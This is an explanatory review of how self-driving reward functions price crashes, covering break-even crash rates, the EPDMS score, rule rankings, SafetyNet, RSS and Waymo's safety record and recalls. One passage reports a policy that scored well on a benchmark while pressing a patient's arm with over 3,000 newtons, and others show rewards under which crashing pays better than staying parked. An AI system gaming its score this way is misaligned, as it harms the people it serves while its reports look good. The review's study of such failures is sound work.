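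ReD can't replace methods that generate dangerous scenarios, because it only models the response to them. Its preference against collisions is also specified by hand. Schumann and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand to match human behavior in two kinds of conflict, then found a good match in a third. They also tested a traffic model trained on recordings, which reproduced human crash avoidance poorly, probably in part because its training data contained too few critical situations.

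The model could in principle serve as a pseudo-expert, showing a policy how a person would respond to a generated threat, but it reproduces human limitations as well as skill. In one driving-simulator experiment, an oncoming car swerved into the participant's lane. When it swerved at a medium angle, most of the roughly 20 participants collided with it. The model collided in 82 percent of its runs. Evaluating ten times as many plans lowered this to 52 percent, so limited planning time explains part of the failure. These results are compatible with Waymo's description of ReD as a careful, competent driver, but a policy that copied ReD would also learn to crash in this scenario.

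When Schumann and colleagues removed the uncertainty from the model's predictions, the model avoided every collision, mostly by swerving left. An adversarial method with access to the oncoming car's path would therefore classify the crash as avoidable and teach the policy to swerve left. If the oncoming car had returned to its own lane, the same swerve could have caused a head-on crash. Developers could reduce this problem by training on several continuations of each scene, including some in which the other driver corrects the mistake, and choosing an escape that works reasonably well in all of them.

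## How large a crash penalty should be

The size of a crash penalty means little without knowing how many points the car earns for driving. A penalty of 100 is severe if a whole trip earns 1 point and trivial if the car earns 50 points per second. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that collision penalties are among the most common terms in driving rewards. However, many papers omit details needed to judge how large their penalties are.

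Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so they wrote to the other research teams. One of the 10 papers used a task that appeared to make collisions impossible. In the remaining nine, crashing could be compared with other outcomes.

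### A crash, a parked car and a finished trip

For each of nine reward functions, Knox and colleagues estimated the total reward for a car that reaches its destination, one that stays parked, and one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would prefer arriving to staying parked, and staying parked to crashing. But seven of the nine functions gave crashing a higher total than staying parked. The table shows six of the nine functions.

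| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town streets | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Slow driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The crash total in the last row follows from that paper's reward formula. Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which omits the formula's speed term, but their later results include that term. The three reward functions not shown, all for driving in the CARLA simulator, also rank the crash above staying parked.

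Under the roundabout reward, for example, a car moving at 5 meters per second earns 5 points every tenth of a second. A collision deducts 10 points, which the car earns back in a fifth of a second. The car also loses 1 point for each second it stands still, so if something permanently blocks the road, waiting more than 10 seconds loses more points than hitting it. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem and trace it to adding up separate rewards for safety and progress without giving either priority.

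These totals depend on assumptions about speed and trip length, and they ignore discounting. But the crash usually scores hundreds of points higher, so moderate changes to the assumptions would not change the ranking. Knox and colleagues exempt the racing game from real-world safety standards, which leaves six of eight.

### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

Two reward functions ranked the three drives correctly, but their penalties could still have been too small. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice.

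Let S be the total reward for a successful trip, I for an idle car and K for a trip that ends in a crash. If a car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and staying parked are equally good when

I = pS + (1 − p)K.

At this break-even point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, plus the half trip on which it crashes. For trips of length L, the distance per crash is

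L × (p/(1 − p) + 0.5).

Suppose a 1-kilometer trip is worth 10 points, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash is worth −100. Driving and staying parked then score equally when the probability p of completing a trip is 100/110. At that point the car completes 10 trips per crash and drives an average of 10.5 kilometers between crashes. A car that crashes every 11 kilometers on average would therefore score better by driving than by staying parked.

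The average US vehicle is in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, or roughly one every 500,000 kilometers. For the break-even point to match that rate, the crash penalty would have to cancel out the points from about 500,000 successful trips. That is about 5 million points, or 50,000 times the penalty in the example.

The break-even distance was 0.11 kilometers per crash for the intersection task and 1.02 kilometers for the crowd task, which had the strictest reward function of the nine. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with an estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US, which they made by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. A car would be acceptable under even the strictest reward function if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers.

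The factor of 2,000 is rough. In the crowd task, the car covered 40 meters in about 30 seconds, which is walking pace, so many of its collisions would never appear in police records. The result also depends on how a parked car is scored. Knox and colleagues gave it −120 by letting the task's 120-second clock run out. For the highway task, where stopping would be dangerous, they instead assumed that the car never set out, which scores 0. Had they scored the crowd task that way, staying parked would have beaten even a perfect trip, which scores −31.4. The comparison is still useful for finding rewards that are wrong by a factor of thousands, but it can't distinguish a good penalty from one that is ten times too small.

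More recent rewards can fail the same test. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked is worth 0, driving breaks even when the car arrives on 37.5 percent of trips and hits a pedestrian on the rest. This calculation omits the smaller rewards for speed and progress and any separate risk controls, so it describes only the arrival and crash terms, not the finished policy.

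### When a small penalty is enough

A policy trained with a badly sized penalty may still drive safely, because training continues past the break-even point toward the behavior with the highest reward. All nine reward functions gave a successful trip a higher total than a crash, so a policy that can easily avoid crashing gets more reward by doing so.

Let D be the difference in total reward between finishing a trip and crashing. Suppose the safer of two actions loses s points by taking more time, and the other raises the probability of a crash by q. The safer action is better when qD is greater than s.

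In the example above, D is 110. If a van blocks the lane, and driving around it loses 2 points while continuing straight ahead makes a crash certain, any D above 2 is enough, and the policy goes around. If the car is waiting to turn across traffic, and waiting for a larger gap loses 2 points while going now adds a one in 10,000 risk of a crash, waiting is better only if D exceeds 20,000, so the policy turns immediately. A test with 1,000 such turns has about a 90 percent chance of containing no crash, so the policy would probably look safe in both situations.

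Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play policies fit this pattern. Their reward was +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision, so driving would earn the same average reward as staying parked if half of all trips ended in a crash. Yet the policy trained without human data had at-fault collisions in only 2.1 percent of scenes.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that its policy learned to drive safely even with the crash penalty set to zero, and attributes this to its other reward terms, which guide the car away from risky situations before a collision. The car also received no reward after a collision, so crashing still meant losing the reward it could have received by driving on.

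Ending a drive at a collision works as a penalty only if the rest of the drive would have earned points. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm had to reach around pillars, and preliminary runs ended at the first collision. Without an extra reward term for keeping clear of the pillars, the policy ended up colliding every time. The paper calls this a failure to learn but doesn't explain it. One possible cause is that the arm lost points at every time step, so ending the run with a collision stopped the losses. In the final experiments, the arm could pass through a pillar and continue, losing 0.2 points for each step inside it.

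### How a large penalty can keep a car parked

A penalty of 5 million, though the obvious remedy, may lead an unskilled policy to not drive at all. Suppose the policy crashes every 10 kilometers, and each successful 1-kilometer trip still earns 10 points. Driving then loses about 500,000 points per kilometer, while staying parked loses nothing. Staying parked is therefore the better choice, but it gives the policy no practice, so the policy never becomes good enough to drive.

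Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest two solutions. Developers can start with a better policy, such as one trained by imitation, as RAD does. They can also start with a small penalty and raise it to its intended value as the policy improves. In the example, when a policy crashes every 10 kilometers, driving is the better option only if the penalty is below 95. Once the policy can drive 1,000 kilometers per crash, the penalty can rise to nearly 10,000. Because the smaller penalties are temporary, they don't change which policy is best under the final reward.

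This reply is convincing about the goal, but Knox and colleagues did not test whether training would succeed and list this as future work. A policy trained with the small penalty might also learn habits, such as taking narrow gaps, that are slow to unlearn.

Very large penalties also make the reward hard to estimate. If a policy crashes once in 500,000 trips and the penalty is 5 million points, crashes lower the average reward per trip by 10 points. Most small samples of trips will contain no crashes, and the rest will greatly exaggerate this effect. The standard deviation of the reward for a single trip is about 7,000 points, so estimating the average with a standard error of 1 point takes about 50 million trips. GIGAFLOW, which simulated 1.6 billion kilometers in one training run, could supply that many. Doing so would be much harder with a simulator that has to render camera images. Rewards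 that penalize small gaps, like the one in BC-SAC, make learning easier, but someone still has to decide how large that penalty should be.

### Tuning the reward by trial and error

Eight of the research groups that Knox and colleagues contacted explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had trained a policy, watched what it did, adjusted the weights or terms by hand, and repeated this until they were satisfied. A more recent paper, *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026), also reports tuning its reward weights over repeated training runs, with priority given to avoiding collisions.

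A developer who sets the penalty by trial and error can choose a poor one without noticing. The developer stops when the policy looks good with one learning method, one amount of training and one set of roads, but the same reward may produce different behavior with longer training or on other roads. Test drives also reveal only common faults. A developer who watches 1,000 kilometers of driving can notice that the car clips parked vehicles, but can't tell whether it would crash every 50,000 kilometers or every 500,000.

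Knox and colleagues consider trial and error reasonable in two cases. A developer can use it to tune temporary training aids, as long as the reward that defines good driving stays separate. A developer can also change that reward after watching a policy and realizing that the reward leaves out something people care about, because the change then corrects the goal rather than just making training easier.

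Language models can now write reward code, read the results and revise the code automatically. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on simulated robots, then tested 30 design choices and found that only four clearly helped. Later rounds of revision brought smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjusted the reward's weights and seldom changed its structure.

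The study also found policies that scored well on the benchmark by doing the wrong thing. One, trained to scratch a patient's itch, at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's main score did not reflect the problem, although a separate score for human preferences did. Only two people, both study authors, rated the behavior, but the force measurement does not depend on their ratings. It supports the concern that tuning toward a score does not fix a harm the score doesn't measure.

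### Ranked rules and fixed limits

Developers can rank rules by importance instead of deciding how large a crash penalty should be. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced the *rulebook*, a set of rules with priorities among them. It assumes that a car must sometimes break a rule for a more important reason, so the designers specify which rule it should break. They can also give two rules equal priority or leave their order unspecified.

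*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares two paths by the most important rule each one breaks. The path that breaks the less important rule is better. If the two rules are equally important, the path with the smaller violation is better, and if the violations are also equal, the comparison moves on to the next rules in the ranking.

Suppose a rulebook ranks clearance from pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above arriving on time. One path crosses the lane line by a meter, and the other stays in its lane but passes too close to a pedestrian. The first path is better, and would be even if it crossed the line by 2 meters. No saving in time can make up for the lost clearance, so nobody has to decide how many seconds a near-miss is worth.

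Every path through traffic has some probability of a collision. If avoiding collisions always comes first, the best path is the one with the lowest probability, however long it takes. To get the car moving, a developer has to decide how small a risk the car may ignore. Choosing that threshold raises much the same question as choosing the penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a driving system that ranks four goals and uses a threshold for each, and note that people have to tune the thresholds by hand.

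Developers can still use a ranking to catch mistakes before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) ranks safety above progress and progress above comfort, then uses software to check the reward against a model of the vehicle. One check is that no reward increases once the car is in an unsafe situation. If a check fails, the software produces a counterexample that the developer can use to correct the reward. A check like this could reveal, for instance, that a car can earn back a collision penalty in a fifth of a second.

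Developers can also set a limit on crashes, for example by asking for the fastest policy that crashes at most once per 500,000 kilometers. A standard method adds a crash penalty and adjusts it during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is well within it. Developers then only have to choose the crash rate, which they can compare with human driving, and not the penalty itself.

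However, showing with 95 percent confidence that a policy meets this limit takes about 1.5 million kilometers of driving without a crash. The limit also doesn't reward the policy for being safer than required, even where extra safety would require almost no trade-off. And it counts a scraped bumper the same as a death, unless developers set separate limits for crashes of different severity.

### Making the penalty depend on harm

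Most crash penalties are a fixed number. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), for example, a 3.2-second stretch of driving scores −5 if it includes a collision or the car goes more than half a meter off the drivable area. Abouelazm and colleagues object that a fixed penalty is the same for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They recommend a penalty that depends on how severe the crash is and who was hit, plus a smaller continuous penalty for risky driving.

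The crowd-driving reward that Knox and colleagues found to be the strictest does take speed into account. Its penalty is

1,000 × (v² + 0.5),

where v is the car's speed in meters per second. A crash at 5 meters per second costs 25,500 points and one at 10 costs 100,500. The penalty grows roughly in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, so a policy that can't avoid a crash still has a reason to brake. But the formula is the same for a pedestrian and a fixed obstacle. It also uses only the car's own speed, which is a poor guide to the harm when another vehicle is moving fast.

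Speed is easy to measure, but damage and injury are much harder to estimate outside a simulator. A penalty based on the wrong quantity can also rank crashes badly. For example, ChauffeurNet's pixel-overlap loss can penalize a long scrape more than a direct hit on a pedestrian.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, so that developers don't have to invent weights. Governments price small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, for which the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million in 2020. If a 1-kilometer trip is worth $1 to everyone involved and a fatal crash costs $11.6 million, driving breaks even at one fatal crash per 11.6 million kilometers.

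The average US vehicle is in a fatal crash about once every 95 million kilometers, so this break-even rate is about eight times worse than the human rate. The dollar per kilometer is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out injuries and repairs. But even a carefully derived price doesn't guarantee that driving becomes worthwhile only once a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver, so a developer who wants that guarantee has to require it separately.

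The value of the trip is also hard to set. If a car's reward is proportional to how much of the route it completes, a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway earns as much as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi. They also warn against counting the same harm twice, which would happen if a reward included both a collision penalty that covers damage to the car and a separate charge for repairs.

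### What a crash costs under EPDMS

EPDMS, the NAVSIM driving score that Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, seems to avoid the problem by multiplying. Li, Zhang and colleagues give its formula as

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC) / 16.

The multiplied terms cover at-fault collisions, drivable ground, driving direction and traffic lights, in that order. The averaged terms cover progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two kinds of comfort (HC and EC). An at-fault collision with a road user sets NC, and therefore the whole score, to zero. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), only the averaged terms "allow compromise."

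That is true within a scene, but a benchmark result is an average over thousands of scenes, so small gains in other scenes can offset a crash in one. Suppose a policy scores 0.90 in every scene. Raising its progress term by 0.1 would add 5 × 0.1 / 16, or about 0.03, to each score. If the faster driving also causes at-fault collisions in 3.4 percent of scenes, the average stays at 0.90, and a developer could not tell the two versions apart by EPDMS alone.

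EPDMS passes Knox and colleagues' first test, since a crash scores 0 and a parked car can score 11/16, or 0.69, by getting full marks for everything except progress. It does badly on the break-even test, because a policy that drives perfectly in 69 percent of scenes and crashes in the rest averages the same score as the parked car. If each scene covers 40 meters, that is about one crash per 110 meters, close to the break-even distance for the intersection reward.

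These trade-offs matter more because developers use scores like EPDMS to train policies as well as to compare them. ZTRS learns from NAVSIM's rule scores, and *CARE-Drive* (2026) uses PDMS, the predecessor of EPDMS, directly as a reward for reinforcement learning.

*NAVSIM* (2024) took the weights for the averaged terms in PDMS from the rule-based planner PDM-Closed and a 2023 driving competition. Giving those terms equal weights left the top three entries in NAVSIM's own competition unchanged, so the ranking does not seem very sensitive to these weights. That check did not change how the score treats collisions.

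The hard test penalizes a crash more heavily by using two stages. It multiplies the score in the original scene by a weighted average of scores in several follow-up scenes, according to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026). A crash in the original scene therefore reduces the combined score to zero, while a crash in a follow-up scene with a weight of 0.2 removes at most a fifth of it.

EPDMS waives penalties for rules that the human driver also broke, which can excuse far too much when the scoring software fails. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, tested a program that drives straight ahead without any information about other road users. With one documented set of software versions, it scored 79.6 on the ordinary NAVSIM test, while the recorded human drives scored 74.0.

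A numerical error had sent the simulated cars kilometers off the road. Because the human drives went off the road too, the scorer exempted nearly every policy from the rules on drivable ground, direction and lane keeping. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the human drives scored 88.9 and the blind program 13.3. The error depends on the software versions, so it doesn't invalidate NAVSIM results in general. A published result on the hard test came out correctly with newer versions but as zero with the faulty ones.

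### Learning the weights from people

Developers could try to learn the right trade-offs from human judgments. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li et al., 2025) compared EPDMS with human preferences on pairs of paths. In 663 test pairs, one path kept to its lane and the other left it but made more progress. The lead author, who judged the whole test set, preferred the human driver's path in 91.7 percent of these pairs. EPDMS often scored the other path higher, for example when the human had moved over slightly to pass a stopped vehicle.

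*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to decide which EPDMS rules apply in a given scene. It used 33,577 two-second clips of human driving that people had labeled as reasonable or unreasonable. When a random reasonable clip was paired with a random unreasonable one, DriveJudge ranked the reasonable clip higher in about 79 percent of pairs, compared with 58 percent for EPDMS and 50 percent for guessing.

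Both studies provide good evidence that fixed rules misjudge lane keeping and progress, but little evidence about how heavily to penalize a crash. The human drives in NAVSIM have an average collision score of 1.00, and the pairs in *DriveCritic* differ only in lane keeping and progress. *DriveJudge* also uses ordinary human driving, which rarely includes a crash. Its published formula takes a weighted average of all the rules that apply, including the collision rule, so a crash would lower the score but not necessarily to zero.

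People could instead compare imagined outcomes, such as a five-minute delay and a one-in-a-million risk of injuring someone. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. Designers could use it to test a crash penalty against these comparisons. According to the paper, the measure can be misleading if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. This is a serious problem for crashes because people find very small probabilities hard to judge.

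*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the developer's reward as evidence of what the developer wants, not as an exact statement of it. A developer who sets a crash penalty of 100 after testing on quiet streets has shown that 100 works there. This gives little evidence about a crowded school crossing, where much larger penalties would fit the developer's choice equally well. The method keeps every candidate reward that could explain that choice and plans cautiously where the candidates differ. A car might then slow down at the crossing even though the written penalty is too small to justify it. But the method only considers the candidates it is given, so someone still has to include rewards that make a crash much worse than the written penalty does.

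## Safety checks in the vehicle and the record on public roads

A trained policy can still propose a path into the side of a bus, however well developers choose the crash penalty, because training only makes such paths less likely. Many developers therefore add a separate program that tests each proposed path while the car is driving and replaces any that fail. They can change this program's rules without retraining the policy.

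### How SafetyNet replaces a path

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, describe a system of this kind that drove in downtown San Francisco. They built it at Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary. Its planner is a neural network trained by imitation on 300 hours of human driving, with perturbations added. The planner receives the positions of other road users, a detailed map and the state of the traffic lights. A *fallback layer* then handles each path the planner proposes:

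1. It checks that the car can physically follow the path. Acceleration, curvature and their rates of change have to stay within limits taken from vehicle tests, which the developers usually tightened for comfort.
2. It rejects the path if it runs a stop sign or red light, violates another driver's right of way, or leaves the drivable surface.
3. It compares the car's planned positions with the predicted positions of other road users. It rejects the path if they overlap, or if the distance, time gap or time to collision is too small.
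4. If the path passes, the car follows it. If not, the layer generates alternatives that stay in the lane while holding a speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on these and picks the one closest to the planner's original path.

Suppose the planner's path clips a stopped bus, and both gentle braking and an emergency stop would pass the checks. The layer chooses gentle braking because it is closer to what the planner proposed. Unlike Hydra-MDP's weighted scores, this procedure never trades similarity to human driving against a collision. The developers therefore don't have to decide how heavily to weight a crash, though they still have to choose the smallest acceptable gap.

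Vitelli and colleagues tested the same planner with and without the fallback layer, so the difference in results measures the effect of the checks. The simulations used 80 hours of recorded driving, and other road users could brake for the ego vehicle.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
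| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The checks prevented 95 percent of collisions in simulation but made the car hesitate more often. With the checks, the car still had one collision per 217 miles, roughly 1,400 times the rate of police-reported crashes for the average US vehicle. The two rates aren't closely comparable, since the simulation counted any approach within 5 centimeters of a road user, obstacle or road edge as a collision. The simulated rate is also imprecise because it is based on few events. If the test drives averaged 15 miles per hour, they covered 1,200 miles and included five or six collisions with the checks on.

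Training the planner on more human driving reduced its collisions only slowly. With the fallback layer, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that developers can safely deploy such immature planners. The simulations don't fully support that conclusion, because the checks still missed some failures. In one, the planner had driven close to the line dividing the car from oncoming traffic, which no check prohibited. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path could not keep a comfortable distance from it.

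The researchers also reviewed the planner's mistakes by hand. It cut corners and seemed to treat buses and trucks as if they were the size of cars. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming vehicles, which they attribute to the perturbations used in training. If they are right, the synthetic examples meant to teach recovery also caused these dangerous failures to yield, which a hand-written right-of-way rule had to correct.

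The system drove a little over 150 miles on public roads with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 percent of the driving time. The distance is far too short to estimate a crash rate, but the fallback layer's share of driving time shows that the planner needed frequent correction outside simulation too.

Such a check also depends on the car's perception. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the planner can't take that person into account, and the fallback layer can't detect an overlap between the pedestrian and the car's planned path.

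### Rules for a safe distance

SafetyNet's developers chose their minimum gaps by judgment, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) derives minimum gaps from assumptions about how cars brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as a standard that anyone could inspect and verify.

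The rule for following another car considers a bad case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind takes time to respond, may even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B.

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the response time. The car behind accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at b. The car ahead brakes at B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

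Suppose both cars are traveling at 15 meters per second (34 miles per hour). Let the response time be 1 second, a be 2 meters per second squared, b be 4 and B be 8. The car behind covers 16 meters before it starts to brake. It is then traveling at 17 meters per second and needs another 36 meters to stop. The car ahead stops in 14 meters. The required gap is therefore 38 meters, or about two and a half seconds of driving at the initial speed.

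If developers assume that the car behind will also brake at 8 meters per second squared, the required gap falls to 20 meters. The larger gap protects against weaker braking, but in dense traffic other drivers will keep moving into it. The formula shows how the required gap changes with the assumed braking rate, but developers still have to choose that rate.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars obeying the RSS rules for speed and following distance do not collide, and extended the proof to working code. The guarantee holds only under the model's assumptions. For example, if the car ahead hits a stationary truck and stops almost at once, the car behind would need a gap of 52 meters to avoid a collision. With a gap of 38 meters, it could hit the wreck at about 11 meters per second.

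*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that RSS would lead to zero accidents if every car followed it, and that it permits assertive driving but prohibits aggressive driving. Where the line between the two belongs depends on what a particular society accepts. So although RSS avoids assigning a value to the harm of a crash, people still have to decide how much caution to expect from one another.

### Waymo's description of its system

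Waymo also combines a learned policy with a separate check. The following account comes from the company, so it is good evidence of the system's design but weak evidence of how well each part works.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic, all built on one large model. The Driver combines camera, lidar and radar data and generates paths for the car. Because the full model is too big to run in a vehicle, Waymo trains a smaller one to reproduce its behavior. The Simulator generates traffic, including potential collisions, and Waymo trains the Driver in these simulations by reinforcement learning.

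The Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them, and tests the result in simulation before release. This resembles the methods that correct a policy's own mistakes, except that many of these mistakes happened on public roads. Waymo reports that its driverless miles now far exceed its manually driven ones, so its data include many states that the policy produced and that recordings of human drivers can't supply.

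Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a separate, AI-based validation layer in the car that tests every path the Driver generates against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer therefore seems to mix fixed limits with learned judgment, whereas SafetyNet applies a short list of written rules.

Waymo calls the layer independent, but the December account suggests that it is only partly so. The model that generates the car's paths also produces signals for validating them, and the Critic builds on the same foundation model as the Driver. Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework." A Critic that tends to miss the same problems as the Driver would reduce that risk only partly.

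Waymo also criticizes pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because their decisions are hard to inspect. SafetyNet's results support adding a check to an imperfect planner, but there is no good evidence on whether Waymo's cars crash less often than those of a company that relies less on explicit rules. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) points out that comparing crash rates requires mileage, which only a few operators publish. The companies' sensors, maps and service areas would also differ, so a difference in crash rates might not be due to the rules.

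### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with human drivers, they were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

Waymo gives more detail for the first 170.7 million of these miles, through December 2025. The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same counties, including drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. The comparison gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

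The last column of the table gives a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the crash counts. The calculation treats the human rate as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The rows below the first two list injury crashes by type and leave out some smaller categories.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 38 | 3 | 92% | 77–98% |
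| Any injury | 666 | 122 | 82% | 78–85% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 262 | 10 | 96% | 93–98% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 102 | 57 | 44% | 28–58% |
| Single vehicle | 46 | 2 | 96% | 84–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 66 | 5 | 92% | 82–98% |
| Cyclist injured | 46 | 7 | 85% | 69–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 31 | 6 | 81% | 58–93% |

Rear-end crashes fell least and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Jang analyzed federal crash reports from all operators for 2021 to 2024, most of them from Waymo. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times as often as another vehicle struck them (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. Jang found no sign, in how the cars were moving at impact, that driverless cars were being hit because they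 braked abruptly.

Other studies also find large reductions. Waymo says a peer-reviewed paper by its researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Jang cites a 2026 analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, which found that Waymo's cars were in 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. This is the most independent estimate of the crash rate. The reduction it found is smaller than Waymo's figure for injuries, partly because it measures a different outcome.

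*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo on insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88 percent lower and bodily-injury claims 92 percent lower than for human drivers overall. Compared only with people driving the latest generation of cars, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so newer vehicles don't seem to explain the difference.

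Empty cars also explain some of the difference in injuries. A driverless car has no driver to hurt, and Jang found that 52 percent of driverless cars in crashes had nobody on board. Having fewer people in cars prevents injuries, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Among the more serious crashes, 28 percent of those involving any driverless car caused an injury, compared with 44 percent of those involving an occupied one. Scaling up Waymo's injury crashes by that ratio lowers its 82 percent reduction to about 71 percent. This is a rough estimate because trips with passengers may differ in route and time of day.

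Fatal crashes remain too rare for a precise comparison. At the national average of one fatal crash per 59 million miles, a fleet would be in about five over 270 million miles. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have raised another limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's service as a whole crashes less than people do on the same streets. They can't isolate the effect of synthetic recovery examples, a collision penalty or the validation layer, because the cars also have lidar, detailed maps and remote assistance, alcohol never impairs their driving, and Waymo keeps them out of some conditions. The figures also combine many software releases, so they can't show whether a particular change in training made the cars safer. That evidence has to come from controlled tests such as SafetyNet's or simulations such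 as BC-SAC's.

### Floodwater that the car had detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed, but drove on. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall its fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains the company's account, covers 3,791 vehicles and warns that entering such water can lead to loss of control.

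The car detected the water and slowed down, so perception was not the main problem. The car lacked a reliable way to decide to stop. The filing doesn't show whether Waymo had written no rule for stopping on faster roads, or whether the system gave too much weight to something else, such as the risk of stopping in fast traffic.

Waymo's first remedy was to use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. These restrictions are another way to supply knowledge about danger by hand, without requiring the policy to learn anything.

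### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, is more specific about the cause. It covers 3,871 vehicles and lists two groups of incidents. In April, six Waymos in Phoenix failed to recognize signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

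The Phoenix incidents were failures of recognition. Waymo's filing attributes the Bay Area incidents to the system wrongly prioritizing other freeway dangers, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. So at least some of the cars may have recognized the closure but entered because the system ranked another danger above it.

Suppose traffic ahead stops suddenly and the only free lane is behind a row of cones. A system that ranks distance from other vehicles above staying out of closed lanes will drive between the cones. That is sensible if the lane is empty, but the car could hit anyone working there. Reversing the order protects workers, but the car might then hit the stopped traffic to avoid an empty lane. The right choice depends on who is in the lane and how severe each crash would be.

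Waymo's June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority than other freeway hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Every driverless vehicle had the update by June 29.

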